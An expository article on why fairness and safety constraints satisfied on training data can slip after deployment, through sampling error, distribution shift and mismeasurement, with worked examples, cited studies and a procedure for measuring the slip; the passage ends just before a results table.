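# Do constraints met in training still hold after deployment?

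## What a constraint with a tolerance promises, and about which data

Training a machine-learning model usually means minimizing the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does its task on a set of examples. Many applications also have a requirement that the loss leaves out. A bank that predicts which borrowers will repay may also have to accept two groups of applicants at similar rates, and a chatbot has to help its users without helping them do harm. In constrained training, the developer expresses this requirement (the constraint) as a measured quantity, sets the largest acceptable value (the tolerance), and trains the model to do the task as well as it can within that limit. The violation is the measured quantity minus the tolerance, so a model meets the constraint when its violation is zero or negative.

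A bank might require its lending model to accept two groups, A and B, at rates that differ by at most 0.05. On the 20,000 past applications in the training sample, the model accepts 62% of group A and 58% of group B. The gap is 0.04, so the violation is 0.04 − 0.05 = −0.01, and the constraint holds. But those cases are closed, and the bank and its regulator care about the people who apply next year. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) asked whether a classifier trained to 80% parity between groups would still reach 80% on new examples. They answered "not quite", even when the new examples come from the same source. The constraint depends on data, so training can overfit it just as it can overfit the loss.

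### Limits, rankings and weights

The bank could have used a strict priority order or a weighted sum instead of a tolerance. Under a strict priority order, equal acceptance comes first and accuracy only breaks ties, so a model with a gap of 0.001 beats one with a gap of 0.002 no matter how many more defaults it lets through. Sampling noise in both figures is larger than the difference between them, so the choice would depend largely on chance. With a tolerance, accuracy alone decides once the gap is at or below 0.05. Under a weighted sum, the bank would minimize the loss plus a coefficient times the gap. The coefficient sets how much extra loss the bank accepts for a given reduction in the gap, but it doesn't specify a gap, and the bank learns the resulting gap only after training.

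Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that fixed penalty weights are often the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. One reason is accountability, since relaxing a limit from 0.05 to 0.08 visibly changes the problem, while lowering a weight looks like routine tuning. Another reason is mathematical. Suppose the task is to minimize cos *x*, for *x* between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin *x* at or below some limit ε between 0 and 1. The right answer is *x* = arcsin ε, which uses the whole allowance. But the weighted sum cos *x* + *c* sin *x* is concave on that interval, so its minimum is always at π/2, which breaks the limit, or at 0, which uses none of the allowance. No weight *c* gives the right answer, and deep networks rarely have the convexity that would rule such cases out. Ramirez and colleagues grant that weights suit soft preferences with no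 natural threshold, and that a limit met in training may fail on new data, though a weighted sum has no advantage there.

### The constrained problem and its multiplier

In general form, the developer looks for model parameters θ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[\ell(x;\theta)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[c(x;\theta)] \le \varepsilon .$$

*P* is the population that supplied the training examples, ℓ is the loss on one case, *c* is the constraint loss on one case, and ε is the tolerance. Cotter and colleagues write the same problem but include the tolerance in the constraint loss, so the limit is zero, and they allow several constraints at once. The bank needs two constraints because neither rate A nor rate B may exceed the other by more than 0.05. An acceptance rate is an average of ones and zeros, so a difference between two rates fits the formula.

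The usual way to enforce the limit is to build it into the objective, in an expression known as the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(x;\theta)] + \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[c(x;\theta)] - \varepsilon\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0 .$$

The number λ is a Lagrange multiplier. Training alternates two moves. With λ held fixed, a gradient step changes θ so as to lower the Lagrangian. Then λ itself moves, by the rule

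$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta(\hat c - \varepsilon)\big),$$

where ĉ is the average cost just measured and η is a step size. While the model violates the constraint, λ grows and later steps put more weight on cost. While the model meets it with room to spare, λ shrinks and the steps go mostly toward lowering the loss. If the process settles, either the average cost sits exactly at ε or λ has fallen to zero and the limit makes no difference. A weighted sum is the special case η = 0.

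Ramirez and colleagues compared fixed coefficients with multipliers on a small classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values, spread over six orders of magnitude, first as coefficients and then as step sizes for the multiplier. Fifteen of the step sizes hit the target, but none of the coefficients did. Accuracy was 84% at the target, compared with 74% for the coefficient that came closest. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a coefficient that worked. Multipliers have problems too. For example, the plain alternating updates don't converge on the cosine problem without some damping.

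The most important symbol for anyone judging a deployed model is ĉ, which is an average over the cases in hand, as measured by the available instrument. The update contains no term for the population or for later cases.

### What people constrain

The bank's limit is an instance of demographic parity, which requires groups to receive positive decisions at equal or nearly equal rates. Equal opportunity requires nearly equal rates only among people who merit a positive decision, here the applicants who would repay, so checking it takes some knowledge of who would have repaid. The 80% rule, which Cotter and colleagues mention as a standard in some US laws, requires the lower rate to be at least 80% of the higher. Acceptance rates of 10% and 6% meet the bank's 0.05 limit but fail the 80% rule because their ratio is 0.6, while rates of 60% and 50% break the limit and pass the rule.

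The standard model for systems that act over time is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At each step, the system observes a state and picks an action according to its policy, the environment moves to a new state, and the step yields a reward and a cost. The aim is to find a policy that maximizes expected total reward while keeping expected total cost at or below a limit. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) use simulated robots, episodes of up to 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25 per episode. The expected totals are averages over the episodes that the training environment produces. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) therefore call such guarantees "distribution-dependent". They found that policies that met their constraints on the simulated diabetes patients used in training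 frequently violated safety requirements on other patients.

A chatbot's harmfulness can't be counted directly, so developers train a cost model on human judgments of which answers are more harmful, and limit its average score. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal of Safe RLHF, a method of fine-tuning chatbots, as maximizing a learned helpfulness score while keeping the average learned cost at or below a limit. The multiplier is then a shadow price, the amount of helpfulness gained per extra unit of permitted harm. Both the multiplier and the limit are defined by the cost model's score, which may not match actual harm.

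### Four terms between the training check and the truth

Write *S* for the training sample, *P* for the population behind it, and *Q* for the deployment distribution, meaning the source of the cases that the model meets in use. Let *c* be the cost as the developer measures it and *c*\* the true cost. For any given model,

$$
\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[c^*]-\varepsilon}_{\text{true violation}}
= \underbrace{\hat{\mathbb{E}}_S[c]-\varepsilon}_{\text{training violation}}
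+ \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_P[c]-\hat{\mathbb{E}}_S[c]}_{\text{sampling error}}
+ \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[c]-\mathbb{E}_P[c]}_{\text{shift}}
+ \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[c^*]-\mathbb{E}_Q[c]}_{\text{mismeasurement}} .
$$

The intermediate quantities cancel, so the equation holds for every model without assumptions. It applies to a gap between two rates as well as to a plain average.

Some invented numbers for the bank show how the terms add up. Suppose the bank doesn't record applicants' group membership but infers it from their addresses, and that it opens branches in a new region after training the model.

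| Where the gap comes from (invented figures) | Gap | Term of the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Training sample, inferred groups | 0.040 | Training violation: −0.010 |
| Whole population, inferred groups | 0.048 | Sampling error: +0.008 |
| Next year's applicants, inferred groups | 0.063 | Shift: +0.015 |
| Next year's applicants, actual groups | 0.075 | Mismeasurement: +0.012 |

The four terms sum to 0.025, which is the true gap of 0.075 minus the tolerance of 0.05. In a large enough test on fresh applications from the old population, the model would have shown a gap near 0.048 and passed.

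More applications from the old population would shrink the sampling error but not the shift or the mismeasurement. If a model were chosen without reference to the sample, sampling error would be as likely to make it look better than it is as to make it look worse. But training searches many parameter settings for ones with an acceptable cost on *S*, and this favours settings that look better on *S* than they are. Cotter and colleagues therefore expect a slight violation on new data, and propose setting the multiplier on separate data from those used to fit the model. Estimating the shift requires cases from *Q*, and estimating the mismeasurement also requires the true cost for at least some of those cases. For the bank, that means asking applicants which group they belong to.

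Training to a limit of 0.015 would leave room for the 0.035 that the last three terms add, but this might not be enough, because the retrained model would have its own sampling error, shift and mismeasurement, which could differ in size. The terms can also be negative and offset one another, so a model can meet its limit in deployment by luck. The division between shift and mismeasurement is partly a matter of convention, since the identity counts every error the instrument makes on cases met in use as mismeasurement, including errors it did not make on the training population.

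A scorer that overstates violations can do damage, even though the error looks harmless. In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) trained a small model that answers questions about images, with a limit of 0.10 on harmful help and another of 0.10 on needless refusals, and used an off-the-shelf model as the scorer. On benign prompts, the scorer put the refusal rate at 0.18 when the labelled rate was 0.02, an overstatement of 0.16. Han shows that when a scorer overstates an average by *b* and the multiplier settles strictly between zero and its cap, the true rate settles at ε − *b*, where ε is the limit. Here that is 0.10 − 0.16 = −0.06, which no model can reach. The multiplier on refusals therefore kept growing even though needless refusals were rare, and the resulting pressure against refusing weakened the limit on harm. The model gave harmful answers to 7.6% of held-out adversarial prompts, compared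 with 8.9% under standard training with no limits and 4.8% once Han had corrected the scorer's average. (The reference labels came from another language model, so the true rates are themselves estimates, although a human audit supported the results.) Ramirez and colleagues suggest reading a multiplier that never stops growing as a sign that the constraint cannot be satisfied. In Han's run, the constraint could not be satisfied as the scorer measured it, but the labelled refusal rate was well below the limit.

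### Averages, single cases and unlucky samples

A limit on an average allows bad cases as long as enough good ones offset them. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that has zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is within the limit of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost four times the limit. The same happens with trained policies. On one navigation task, policies trained with Constrained Policy Optimization, a standard algorithm, had a mean cost of 19, while the worst tenth of their episodes averaged 139.

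A chance constraint limits how often bad cases occur. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, apply one to the fine-tuning of language models, requiring that the share of safety examples on which the model has worsened by more than a threshold stay below a stated level. They prove that a harm with mean at most μ can still exceed a threshold τ in a share α of cases, provided that ατ is less than μ. If the harm is never negative, Markov's inequality limits the share of cases above τ to at most μ/τ, so with a mean limit of 25, no more than a quarter of episodes can exceed 100. This loose bound no longer holds when the measured quantity can be negative, because improvements on easy prompts can then offset any amount of damage on a few others.

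A chance constraint limits the average of an indicator that equals one for a bad case and zero otherwise, so the four-term identity applies to it unchanged. A limit on every case instead requires that failures never happen, which testing alone cannot establish. Even a thousand independent trials without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. To show that failures never happen, the developer needs an argument about the mechanism, for example that a component physically prevents the act.

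Guarantees also differ in how they treat the luck of the sample. Suppose that a developer uses a data set *D* to choose a threshold and then applies the threshold to a new case. A guarantee in expectation states that the average cost is at most ε when one averages over both the new case and all the data sets that might have turned up. A guarantee with high probability makes a claim about the data set that did turn up:

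$$\mathbb{P}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_x[c] \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1-\delta .$$

In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) present a method with a guarantee in expectation. They applied it to a model that outlines growths in images of the gut, with a limit of 0.1 on the average share of each growth that the outline misses. They set the threshold on 1,000 images, tested it on 781 others, and repeated this over 1,000 random splits of the data. The mean miss rate was 0.0987, within the limit, with a standard deviation of 0.0114 across splits. If the results were roughly bell-shaped, around 45% of the splits exceeded the limit, though some of the spread comes from the finite test sets. A hospital would have only one split, and no way of knowing whether its miss rate was above the limit.

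*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines the stronger promise with the same two numbers, ε (which it writes as α) and δ. The probability that the developer draws a calibration set that leaves the risk above the limit is at most δ. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025), an overview of such methods, suggests that this guarantee may be the more relevant one in practice. To obtain it, the developer computes an upper confidence bound on the risk and checks that bound, instead of the estimate, against the limit.

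The δ covers the risk of drawing an unlucky sample from the right source, but not the risk of sampling from the wrong source. The overview bounds the effect of shift on conformal prediction, a technique that outputs a set of possible answers with a stated rate of missing the correct one. The miss rate may rise by up to twice the total variation distance between the calibration data and the new cases. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. A distance of 0.05 could raise a stated miss rate from 10% to 20%.

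## Measuring how far a fairness constraint slips on fresh data from the same population

Training favours models that look better on their sample than they are, and the effect can be strong even with few models to choose from. Suppose the bank compares ten models whose true gaps are all 0.06, above the tolerance of 0.05, and a gap measured on its sample has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 0.02. Each model has a 31% chance of showing a gap of 0.05 or less. If the errors are independent, there is about a 97% chance that at least one model passes, and the bank will keep that one. Gradient training compares far more than ten settings, although their errors are strongly correlated.

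Training also tends to produce a model that only just meets the fairness tolerance. Even without selection, such a model would exceed the tolerance on roughly half of all fresh samples.

The size of the error depends on how many cases each group supplies. A rate *p* measured on *n* independent cases has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and for a gap between two groups the errors combine:

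$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A}+\frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}} .$$

If the bank's 20,000 applications divide evenly between the groups, the measured gap has a standard error of 0.007. If only 2,000 of them come from group B, the standard error rises to 0.012, and the measured gap of 0.04 is less than one standard error below the tolerance. Group B then accounts for 90% of the variance, so collecting more applications from group A would hardly reduce the standard error.

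### Slippage in the 2018 experiments

*Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018), a companion to the paper on well-generalizing classifiers, gives early evidence on the size of the slip, though its main aim was to solve the training problem. An acceptance rate counts yes-or-no decisions, so it has no useful gradient, and a common remedy was to replace the count with a smooth stand-in throughout. Cotter and colleagues used the stand-in only to update the model's parameters, and used the real count to update the multipliers. They then computed a random mixture of the models produced during training that met the constraints exactly on the training sample where possible. They split each data set at random into training, validation and test parts, so all three parts came from the same population.

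The table gives the results of this mixture on six tasks. Each violation is the largest among the task's constraints.

| Task | Training examples | Training violation | Validation violation | Test violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 31,647 | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.002 |
| Adult (income) | 34,189 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.056 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 4,320 | 0.000 | 0.085 | 0.011 |
| Business records | 11,560 | 0.000 | 0.075 | 0.090 |
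| Map queries | 420,000 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.018 |
| Search filtering | 1,282,532 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.013 |

The test violation exceeded the training violation on all six datasets. The models were tiny by current standards (the largest had fewer than 100,000 parameters), so the results are weak evidence of how much a modern network would slip. But the total number of examples was a poor guide to how much the violation grew. Bank marketing and Adult are about the same size, yet the violation grew by 0.002 on bank marketing and 0.038 on Adult. Bank marketing was divided into five age groups of about 6,300 training cases each, and demographic parity uses every case in a group.

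The business-record task, which asks whether two descriptions refer to the same business, had the worst slippage. The model had to find at least 95% of true matches in each of 16 countries, and the same share among chain and non-chain businesses, with one further constraint on accuracy. Across the eight variants of the new method, violations ranged from 0 to 0.095 in training and from 0.075 to 0.19 on the test data. Cotter and colleagues attributed the slippage to the small amount of data from some countries. Using the smooth stand-in throughout gave much smaller test violations, from −0.008 to 0.042, but 25–34% of test decisions were wrong, compared with 17–21% for the new method.

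Some of this slippage has causes other than fitting the constraints. The violation of a model trained with no constraints also rose, from 0.173 to 0.236. Taking the worst of many noisy rates produces a measured violation even when the true rates are equal. Suppose each of the 16 countries had 50 true matches in the test set (an invented figure) and the model found exactly 95% of matches in every country's population. The worst country in the test would still show a rate of about 89% on average, a violation of 0.06.

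### What tolerance a count can check

On Adult, a set of census records, the task was to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Under the constraint, a form of equal opportunity, the model had to give positive predictions to the people in each of four groups who do earn that much at 95% or more of the overall rate for such earners. The constrained mixture violated this constraint by 0.0559 on the test set, no less than the 0.0555 of a model trained without constraints. Cotter and colleagues pointed out that the constraint for Black people was based on only 345 positive cases in training, 42 in validation and 179 in the test set.

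The next table shows the precision those counts give when the true rate is 0.9. The last column gives the smallest tolerance, equal to 3.29 standard errors, that makes it possible to distinguish a model with no shortfall from one exactly at the limit, with a 5% risk of error in each direction.

| Part of the data | Positive cases | Standard error | 95% margin | Smallest tolerance it can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
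| Training | 345 | 0.016 | ±0.032 | 0.053 |
| Validation | 42 | 0.046 | ±0.091 | 0.152 |
| Test | 179 | 0.022 | ±0.044 | 0.074 |

At an overall rate of 0.9, the Adult constraint allows a shortfall of 0.045. All three samples are too small to check for a shortfall of that size, which would take about 480 positive cases. The training row also understates the uncertainty, because the formula assumes the model was chosen without using data from those 345 people. If the true rate were 0.6 rather than 0.9, every standard error would be about 1.6 times as large.

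These figures also weaken the case that the Adult model overfitted its constraint. If the constraint for Black people was the most violated in both samples, the difference between the validation violation of 0.002 and the test violation of 0.056 is about one standard error. Chance could explain a difference of that size, and a single split can't distinguish chance from overfitting. The COMPAS model's violation moved in the opposite direction, falling from 0.085 on 612 validation cases to 0.011 on 1,225 test cases.

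### How much a fairness score varies between test sets

In *Robustness of Fairness* (2021), Kamp, Li Zhao and Kutty measured the noise in the test by resampling. They used COMPAS, with race as the protected attribute, and a set of 1,000 German loan records, with people aged 25 or younger as the protected group. On each data set they trained four logistic regressions, with and without regularization and with and without the protected attribute as an input. After training, they adjusted each model once for equal opportunity and once for equalized odds, which also requires equal false-positive rates. This gave twelve models per data set, including the unadjusted ones. They held out 1,150 COMPAS cases and 400 loan cases, and drew 800 test sets of the same size from each by sampling with replacement. For every test set they computed accuracy and the gap in true-positive rates.

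The table shows results in percentage points for the unregularized models without the protected attribute. The standard deviations are the square roots of the variances that Kamp and colleagues report.

| Data and model | Accuracy (standard deviation) | Size of gap (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, unadjusted | 62.2 (1.5) | 21.7 (4.5) |
| COMPAS, adjusted for equal opportunity | 58.7 (1.5) | 3.5 (2.5) |
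| German loans, unadjusted | 77.4 (2.1) | 11.0 (5.9) |
| German loans, adjusted for equal opportunity | 75.8 (2.1) | 8.0 (5.3) |

The gap varied more than accuracy for all twelve models on both data sets, and in most resamples the gap went against the protected group. Kamp and colleagues conclude that fairness metrics are less robust than performance metrics. The number of people behind each measure seems enough to explain why the gap varied more. Accuracy uses all 1,150 people, while the gap is the difference between two rates, each calculated only from the people in one group who reoffended. The binomial formula gives a standard deviation of 1.4 points for accuracy, almost exactly what the resampling found.

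Much of the adjusted COMPAS model's apparent extra steadiness comes from ignoring the sign of the gap. If a signed gap varied around zero with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, its size would average 3.5 points with a standard deviation of 2.6, which is close to the reported result. A model that treats the two groups exactly alike could therefore show an average gap of 3.5 points on test sets like these.

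Resampling the test set leaves the model fixed. It shows how reliable one evaluation of the fairness gap is, but it doesn't measure how much larger the gap is on fresh data than on the training data.

### A bound on fairness overfitting

Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) study that difference directly in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*. They trained neural networks on COMPAS with ordinary training and with three methods that push toward demographic parity. All four had a larger gap on test data than on training data, especially when the training set was small. Compared with ordinary training, some of the fairness methods made the difference slightly smaller and others made it larger, in some cases twice as large. A method can lower the gap on the training sample partly by fitting chance patterns in that sample.

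Their theory bounds the average slippage for a given training procedure. Write *n*₀ and *n*₁ for the number of training cases in each group, *V* for the features and group memberships of all *n* cases, and *W* for the trained model. In its simplest form, the bound is

$$\text{average slippage} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{n}{2}\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\Big(\frac{1}{n_0+2}+\frac{1}{n_1+2}\Big)^{2}\right] I(W;V)} .$$

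The mutual information *I*(*W*; *V*) measures how much information the model contains about its training cases. It is zero if the model doesn't depend on them, and is measured here in nats (one fair coin flip carries 0.69 nats). The labels don't appear, because demographic parity doesn't depend on them. The 2s only prevent division by zero when a group is empty.

The proof starts from the fact that, with the group sizes fixed, replacing one person in the sample changes the measured gap by at most 1/(*n*₀ + 2) + 1/(*n*₁ + 2). The Efron–Stein inequality, a standard result on functions of independent variables, turns this bound into a limit on how much a fixed model's measured gap varies from sample to sample. A trained model, however, depends on its sample, and the information term accounts for that dependence.

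For a model that reveals one nat of information, the bound with 1,000 cases is 0.09 for two groups of 500 and 0.24 for groups of 900 and 100. For groups of 980 and 20 it exceeds 1, so it places no limit on the slip. When one group is a tenth of the data, lowering the bound to 0.08 takes 10,000 cases. For equalized odds, Laakom and colleagues divide the sample by label as well as by group, and the bound depends on the smallest of the four cells. With 1,000 cases and one nat, it is 0.18 when the cells are equal in size and 0.86 when the smallest has 50 cases.

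This theory measures slippage against the average gap on fresh samples of the same size, not against the gap in the whole population. That average is above zero even for a perfectly fair model, as the adjusted COMPAS model suggests. The guarantee also holds only on average over training sets.

How much a neural network's weights reveal about its training data is hard to compute, so Laakom and colleagues derive a version of the bound that uses losses instead. They arrange the data in pairs, and a coin flip sends one member of each pair to training and the other to testing. The information term measures how much the difference between the two measured gaps reveals about a coin flip. On COMPAS, the resulting bound followed the observed slippage closely and roughly linearly, but each point in the experiments took 1,050 runs.

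This version of the bound can't hold for every learner. One coin flip carries at most 0.69 nats, so for 1,000 training cases in two equal groups the bound can never exceed about 0.15. But a model that memorizes its training cases could have a gap of 0 on them and close to 1 on everyone else, or the reverse, at any sample size. The close fit on COMPAS is evidence about the tested methods, and extending it to a network with more capacity to memorize would be risky.

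Laakom and colleagues suggest drawing half of every training batch from each group. With gender as the attribute and 2,500 training cases, this reduced the test gap from 0.026 to 0.003 for a method that penalizes the gap itself and from 0.098 to 0.008 for one that penalizes statistical dependence on group. For Prejudice Remover, an older method, the gap fell only from 0.136 to 0.126. They present this as support for the role of group balance in their bound, but the results support it only weakly. Balanced batches add nobody to the smaller group, so the group sizes *n*₀ and *n*₁ stay the same. Without balancing, the dependence method's test gap also stayed near 0.10 from 250 to 2,500 cases, whereas sampling error would have shrunk. Balancing probably helped mainly by reducing the gap in training rather than the slippage between training and test, which is still a good reason to use it.

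### When an empirical parity gap carries over to the population

Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, bound the distance between the measured gap and the gap in the population itself. Let *p*₀ and *p*₁ be the groups' shares of the population, and let κ be a limit, in nats, on how much the model reveals about the features and group memberships in its training sample. Then

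$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|\,\text{population gap}-\text{training gap}\,\big| \;\le\; \Big(\frac{1}{p_0}+\frac{1}{p_1}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\kappa+\ln 2}{2n}} .$$

If training always brings the measured gap within the tolerance, the population gap is on average at most the tolerance plus the right-hand side.

In the proof, each group's rate is an average over the whole sample. Each member of the group contributes their score divided by *p*, the group's share, and everyone else contributes zero. For a group with a 10% share, the terms range from 0 to 10, so a few people can change the average a lot. An information inequality limits the error of each group's average, and the bound is the sum of the two groups' limits.

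The quantity κ is easiest to understand when a developer picks one of *K* fixed models by looking at the data. The choice reveals at most ln *K* nats, or about 5 for 150 models. If the developer makes several choices in succession, each informed by the earlier ones, Zamani and colleagues show that the costs add up. For the bank's 20,000 applications, the bound comes to:

| How the bank arrived at its model | Equal groups | One tenth in group B |
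|---|---|---|
| Fixed before seeing the data (κ = 0) | 0.017 | 0.046 |
| One choice among 150 models (κ ≈ 5) | 0.048 | 0.13 |
| Twenty such choices in a row (κ ≈ 100) | 0.20 | 0.56 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, only the upper-left figure is very useful. The bound is also conservative. For a model fixed in advance and groups of equal size, the bank would need about 55,000 cases to reduce the bound to 0.01, whereas the binomial formula gives an average error of 0.01 with about 6,400 cases when acceptance rates are near one half. For a network trained by gradient descent, κ is usually unknown and may be large enough to push the bound above 1.

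The theorem's conditions are more useful than its numbers. A model that reveals almost nothing about anyone's group can still memorize their other features, so limiting its dependence on the protected attribute doesn't make the measured gap reliable. Any accounting of what is revealed about the data must also include every decision that used the data, such as when to stop training and which checkpoint to keep. Zamani and colleagues warn that releasing validation scores or group-level diagnostics without counting them can invalidate the total. The theorem also assumes the true group shares are known, and estimating them from the sample adds further error. Like the bound on fairness overfitting, the theorem holds only in expectation.

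### A procedure for measuring the slip

Before training, the developer should list the number of cases behind every rate in every part of the data. Equal opportunity leaves fewer cases per group than demographic parity, and equalized odds needs a count for each combination of group and label. These counts show whether there is enough data for a conclusive test. The bank needs about 2,100 people in each group to check a tolerance of 0.05 between two groups whose rates are near 0.6, with the 5% error risks used for Adult. Halving the tolerance would require four times as many people.

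The developer should report an interval for each violation, computed on cases not used to fit or choose the model. For small counts, the usual margin of 1.96 standard errors is unreliable. If 38 of 42 people receive a positive decision, that margin gives an interval from 0.82 to 0.99, while the Wilson interval, which is more reliable for rates near 0 and 1, runs from 0.78 to 0.96. For a gap between groups, resampling the test set gives a usable interval if the developer keeps the gap's sign, so that a fair model's errors average out to zero.

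An interval describes one model on one test set. To estimate slippage, the developer should repeat the random split perhaps 30 times, retrain from scratch each time, and record the test violation minus the training violation. The average of these differences estimates the systematic slip for training sets of that size, and their spread shows how misleading a single split could have been. Because the splits share cases, the spread is not a proper standard error of the average. The developer can use the estimated slip as a safety margin when setting the training limit, and may be able to reduce the slip by fitting the multipliers on separate data. The developer should still check the final model on cases that none of the splits used. Those cases are no longer fresh if the developer retrains after seeing the result.

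When a developer checks many constraints, the interval for the worst one must be wider. For 19 constraints and a total error risk of 5%, the developer can allow each a risk of 0.05/19, or about 0.0026. Each upper limit is then 2.79 standard errors above the estimate instead of 1.64, so keeping the same margin requires nearly three times as many cases. This correction is valid however much the constraints overlap. Some countries or groups will still have too few cases, and the developer should report their constraints as unverified. Merging them with their neighbours would narrow the interval, but the merged average could meet the limit while one of the countries fails it.

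## Training with separate data for the model and the constraint

A network that overfits can meet a fairness limit on its training cases but violate it on new cases, which leaves the multiplier almost no violation to correct during training. On COMPAS, a small network trained without a constraint had a violation of only 0.004 on its training cases but 0.046 on test cases. Imposing the constraint on the same training cases lowered the test violation only to 0.038. Cotter and colleagues report these figures in their paper on well-generalizing classifiers and propose fitting the model on one part of the data and setting the multipliers on another. Developers already use validation data to choose other training settings for the same reason.

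### The two-dataset game

The developer splits the data at random into a training part *T* and a validation part *V*. Let *c*ᵢ be the loss for constraint *i* with its tolerance already subtracted, and let *c̃*ᵢ be a smooth stand-in that is never smaller. The task loss has a weight λ₀, the *m* constraints have weights λ₁ to λₘ, and all the weights are nonnegative and sum to one. Training becomes a game between two procedures, called players, with different objectives:

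$$
\text{model: } \min_\theta\; \lambda_0\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_T[\ell] + \sum_{i=1}^m \lambda_i\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_T[\tilde c_i],
\qquad
\text{weights: } \max_\lambda\; \sum_{i=1}^m \lambda_i\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_V[c_i].
$$

In each round, the model player fits θ on *T* under the current weights. The weight player then measures the violations on *V* and moves weight toward the violated constraints. If the model meets every constraint with room to spare, every constraint's term in the weight player's sum is negative, so weight moves back to λ₀, which adds nothing to that sum.

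In ordinary Lagrangian training, both players act on the same expression, so one player's gain is the other's loss. The standard convergence proofs use this zero-sum property. With two data sets, the model player can improve its objective by fitting chance patterns in *T* while the violation on *V* stays the same, so the game is not zero-sum. Cotter and colleagues therefore require the weight updates to meet a stronger condition, low swap regret, which means that no fixed rule for shifting weight from one constraint to another would have done noticeably better in hindsight than the weights actually used.

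The result is a random mixture of the models from all rounds, in which each model's probability is proportional to its λ₀. A linear program can reduce the mixture to at most *m* + 1 models without increasing the loss or the worst violation on the data used. The bank would then have up to three models and draw one at random for each applicant, so two identical applicants could receive different decisions.

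### Why the bound doesn't depend on model size

Suppose the developer fixes a finite grid of weight vectors and trains one model for each on *T*, before looking at *V*. The validation data can then only select among those models. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of constraints, but it doesn't depend on how many parameters each model has. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that *V* misjudges any one model by a given amount. Adding up these chances over all the grid points and constraints gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

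$$
\big|\,\text{population violation}-\text{validation violation}\,\big| \;<\; B\sqrt{\frac{m\ln(10\tilde B/\xi)+\ln(2m/\delta)}{2\,n_V}} .
$$

Here *n*ᵥ is the number of validation cases, *B* is the width of the range of the constraint losses, *B̃* is the largest absolute value of any loss, and ξ is the accuracy of the optimization. The paper's first algorithm follows this argument by moving the weights to the nearest grid point in each round. The same weights must always produce the same model, because a developer who retrains with new random seeds until *V* looks good adds candidates that the bound doesn't count.

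When the same data set is used for both the model and the constraint, the corresponding bound includes the Rademacher complexity of the models, a measure of how well they can fit random labels. For a network that can memorize its data, this term can be too large for the bound to be useful.

Splitting the bank's 20,000 applications in half leaves 10,000 for validation. With equal groups, two constraints, ξ = 0.01 and 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.13, compared with 0.06 for a single model fixed in advance. The search over weights roughly doubles the bound, whatever the size of the network. But a bound of 0.13 is too loose to support a tolerance of 0.05.

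### The feasibility margin

The bound limits how far the violation can move between *V* and the population, but the violation on *V* could itself be large. For training to succeed there, the theorem needs a model that satisfies every constraint with room to spare. That room is the feasibility margin γ. Write *G*ᵥ for the bound above and *G*ₜ for a bound on the sampling error of *T* across all models in the class. Leaving out small optimization errors in the second line, the guarantee is

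$$
\text{population violation} \le \frac{\xi}{\bar\lambda_0} + G_V,
\qquad
\bar\lambda_0 \ge \frac{\gamma-2G_T-G_V}{\gamma+B_0},
$$

where λ̄₀ is the average weight on the task loss and *B*₀ bounds the range of the average task loss. If the sampling errors exceed the margin, λ̄₀ could be close to zero, and the first inequality then promises nothing. Model complexity returns at this point because *G*ₜ depends on it. The guarantee on the task loss contains *G*ₜ too.

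The bank's margin is at most 0.05, since a gap can't be negative, while *G*ᵥ alone is 0.13. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that training will meet the limit on *V*. But the bank can measure the violation on *V*, and the generalization bound applies to whatever value it finds.

Neither of the algorithms with proven guarantees is practical for neural networks. One assumes a procedure that almost perfectly minimizes any weighted objective, and the other assumes that the task loss and the stand-ins are strongly convex. Cotter and colleagues used two simplified versions without guarantees in their experiments. Algorithm 3 updates the model and the weights at the same time, using random batches from *T* and *V*. Algorithm 4 does the same with ordinary Lagrange multipliers.

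### Results on four data sets

The experiments compared using separate data with a baseline that used all the training cases for both the model and the constraint. The business-record task had the same 19 constraints as in the companion paper. On Adult, each of four groups had to receive positive predictions at a rate of at least 80% of the overall rate. On COMPAS, the positive rate among people who reoffended could be at most 5% higher in any group than overall. On Communities and Crime, where the task is to predict which communities have high crime, the false-positive rate for each of eight kinds of community, defined by racial composition, could not exceed the overall rate.

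The table gives averages over 100 runs of Algorithm 3, each with a new random split of the training cases. "Setting violation" is the largest violation on the data used to set the weights.

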